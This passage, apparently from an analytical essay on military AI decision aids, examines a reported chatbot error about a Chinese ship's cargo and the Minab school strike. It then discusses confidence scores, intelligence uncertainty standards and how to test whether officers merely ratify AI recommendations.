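All of this comes from four anonymous sources. Three days later, Shostack (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* that the other articles he had seen added no new facts, and that it was unclear whether the ship was a merchant or a military vessel. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, but after the story was out it defended its verification of intelligence as rigorous, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026).

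None of these accounts mentions a confidence score. The analyst could have asked the chatbot for one, but even a chatbot with an excellent record could have given a misleading answer. Suppose analysts ask 10,000 questions about ships' cargoes, and only five of the ships carry nuclear components. If the chatbot raises an alarm for all five and for 0.2% of the others, it is right 99.8% of the time, but 20 of its 25 alarms are false. Commanders see mostly the alarms, so a score calibrated over all 10,000 answers would be far too high for the answers that reach them. An accurate score for an alarm would be 20%, and the developer could calculate it only if someone had found out what those 25 ships were carrying.

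The score would also have had to remain in the report after the analyst used AI a second time. A stated confidence of 60% in a chat window doesn't help the report's readers if the report leaves it out. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The Arms Control Association similarly warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' understanding of events. It wants governments to examine supporting sensors and intelligence systems as well as the nuclear command system itself.

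A source trail would have been more useful. If the report had quoted the manifest entry beside the chatbot's interpretation, a reader who knew about such cargoes could have compared the two before any aircraft took off. Shostack suggests that an analyst or commander could ask which parts of a report came from AI. Neither precaution is certain to work, because the reader might make the same mistake as the chatbot. But officials found the error in this case by going back to the underlying intelligence. The published accounts don't explain what made them look, so it is unclear whether they found it through a routine check or by luck.

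### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible, but the military had still not officially acknowledged it as of September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

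The role of outdated data is fairly clear. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old.

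The role of AI is much less clear. Erfan's headline blames AI, but the article describes an unreleased Pentagon review that lists flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also names old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets that day, but does not report that the school was among them. AI could have contributed even if it did not suggest the school. If it assembled in seconds target files that used to take analysts hours, the analysts lost time in which they might have noticed that the building had changed.

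There is no published account of anyone seeing a confidence score for this target. A score could have given some warning if its developer had measured how quickly such records go out of date. Suppose 2% of seven-year-old records describe military buildings that have since become something else. A perfectly calibrated aid would give every target with a record that old a score of 98%. Most people would read that as permission to go ahead, although about 20 in every 1,000 of these targets would no longer be military. A commander who insisted on 99.9% would have to check all of them, and because they would all have the same score, it would not help her decide which to check first.

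The date of the imagery would have been a more specific warning. In the ammunition depot example, an officer who saw "last image: 2019" could have asked for a new photograph. But she might also have ignored the date, because old data was not unusual. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old. A source trail drawn from the database would also have left out the analyst's note, which was in a separate system.

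A new image, a search of the unlinked tool, or target vetting (an optional check of the intelligence's accuracy) could have exposed the error. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the vetting. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. All of these would have brought in information that the database lacked. The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This should help if the AI consults other sources, but an AI that read only the same database would again identify the site as a naval facility.

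### How intelligence analysts report uncertainty

US intelligence agencies already have rules for how human analysts should express doubt. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose current version the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, requires analysts to state how likely a judgment is and how much confidence they have in its basis, and to explain why. It assigns numerical ranges to terms for likelihood: "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and, where appropriate, say what new evidence would change their level of uncertainty.

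In these terms, an aid's confidence score is a likelihood, not what the directive calls "confidence." Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. An analyst would report the same likelihood for the two aids that each gave a 95% chance of an ammunition depot, but would have low confidence in the judgment based on a ten-year-old record and more in the one based on that morning's imagery. An officer who sees that confidence is low knows that one new fact, such as the sale of the building, could change the likelihood a great deal.

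An aid could follow the same format, with a likelihood, a separate rating of the evidence and a short list of dated sources. But the rating would be harder to test than the score. Testers can count how often outputs scored at 95% are right, but "moderate confidence" doesn't specify a frequency to check. A language model can also write that phrase, just as it can write a number, without having weighed the sources.

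The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. To follow this requirement closely, the report on the Chinese ship would arguably have had to disclose that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The published accounts show that someone can reproduce the look of a standard report without doing the checks readers associate with it, but they don't establish whether the directive applied to this report or whether the analyst tried to follow it.

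### Showing a score only with its tested conditions

In *Military AI*, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a confidence score of 87% is informative in the conditions in which testers have validated the system but means almost nothing elsewhere, even though it looks the same on the screen. He therefore proposes always showing the score with the range of situations in which the system was validated and a notice of whether the present case falls inside that range. If the case falls outside, or if calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, he argues that the system's authority to act on its own should automatically shrink and a person should make the decision.

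This proposal is attractive because an armed force could write it into a contract and test it. An auditor could feed the system images from an untested angle and check whether it still offered to act. In the Air Force test, a display that followed Oktenli's rule could have shown that nobody had tested the program on images taken from a near-vertical angle.

Someone or something must detect that conditions have changed. Software can detect changes that appear in recorded data, but no detector catches every other kind of unfamiliar input. Deception is the worst case, because a good decoy looks like a familiar object in familiar conditions. The system would show its normal score and a reassuring notice that the case was within the tested range.

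Defining the tested range is also difficult. Suppose testers distinguish five sensors, four kinds of weather, four ranges of data age and five regions. That gives 400 combinations, so 100 labelled cases for each would require 40,000 cases. If they test each factor separately, a case can fall within every tested range and still be an untested combination, such as an old image from a new sensor in fog.

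The two incidents from 2026 show other limits. At Minab, a rule about old imagery would have worked only if the testers had treated age as a condition. If they had validated the system on typical target records, many of them years out of date, a seven-year-old image could have counted as normal. In the case of the ship, the chatbot had no authority that could have been withdrawn. People asked the question, circulated the answer and ordered the operation. Passing a decision to a human helps only if that human has better information or the time to get it.

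The rule may apply most often when officers have the least time. A new war brings new places, weather and enemy behaviour. If 400 of 1,000 targets on the first day fell outside the tested range, and each took 30 minutes to check, the rule would create 200 hours of work. That work may be justified when the alternative is to strike the wrong building. But a commander has to plan for it by providing more staff or accepting fewer strikes. Otherwise, officers will start to click past the notices.

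### Decision or ratification

More fundamentally, Oktenli argues that a person who approves a recommendation because of a score she can't interpret has not really decided anything. The record names her as the decision-maker, but the machine made the decision and "the human supplied a signature". According to Defense One (2026), Wharton researchers found that people using language models spend less and less time examining the results and rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong.

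The case for accepting a score is that commanders routinely delegate to proven instruments. A ship's captain trusts a depth sounder without understanding its circuits, and gun crews have long used firing tables that other people calculated. Suppose a commander orders an air-defence crew to fire at any object that a well-tested system, operating within its tested conditions, scores above 99% as an incoming missile. She has made the decision in advance for a whole class of cases, with time to study the test results, choose the cut-off and consider the consequences of each kind of mistake. With 20 seconds until impact, her rule will probably give better results than a fresh judgment by the crew. Durán and Jongsma argue in the same way for trusting a validated medical system.

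The opposing case is that a targeting recommendation covers more than an instrument reading does. A depth sounder measures one quantity, and the captain still decides where to steer. A score of 87% that a building is a military site doesn't indicate how many civilians are inside or whether destroying it is worth the harm, so a commander who relies on the score to settle those questions has left them to a system that never assessed them. She can also question a subordinate who recommends a strike. At Minab, a good question would have been "When did you last look at this building?", and a score alone doesn't include that information.

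The argument from instruments therefore works best where a system has a long record in the same conditions and nobody has time to add information. In such cases, it would be more honest to record the person who set the rule, rather than the operator who pressed the button, as the one who decided. The argument works badly for a decision like the one at Minab. The building stood in the same place for years, staff reviewed it several times, and a new photograph could have provided information that no score derived from the old record could provide.

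An armed force can test whether its officers evaluate an AI aid's recommendations or just approve them. An officer who approves 99% of recommendations may be inattentive or may have an excellent aid, so the approval rate alone is not enough to tell. Trainers could put 20 recommendations they know to be wrong into an exercise and count how many each officer approves. They could also show different officers the same evidence with different confidence scores. If approvals follow the score whatever the evidence shows, the officers are not evaluating the recommendations themselves.

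Such exercises would also test the paradox, which Pfaff takes from John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable because people stop paying attention. More errors can get through with a more reliable aid, but only if officers become much less likely to catch them. If an aid is wrong in 5% of cases and officers catch 90% of its errors, 5 errors per 1,000 cases get through. If a better aid is wrong in 1% of cases but officers catch just 20% of its errors, 8 get through. If they catch 60%, only 4 do.
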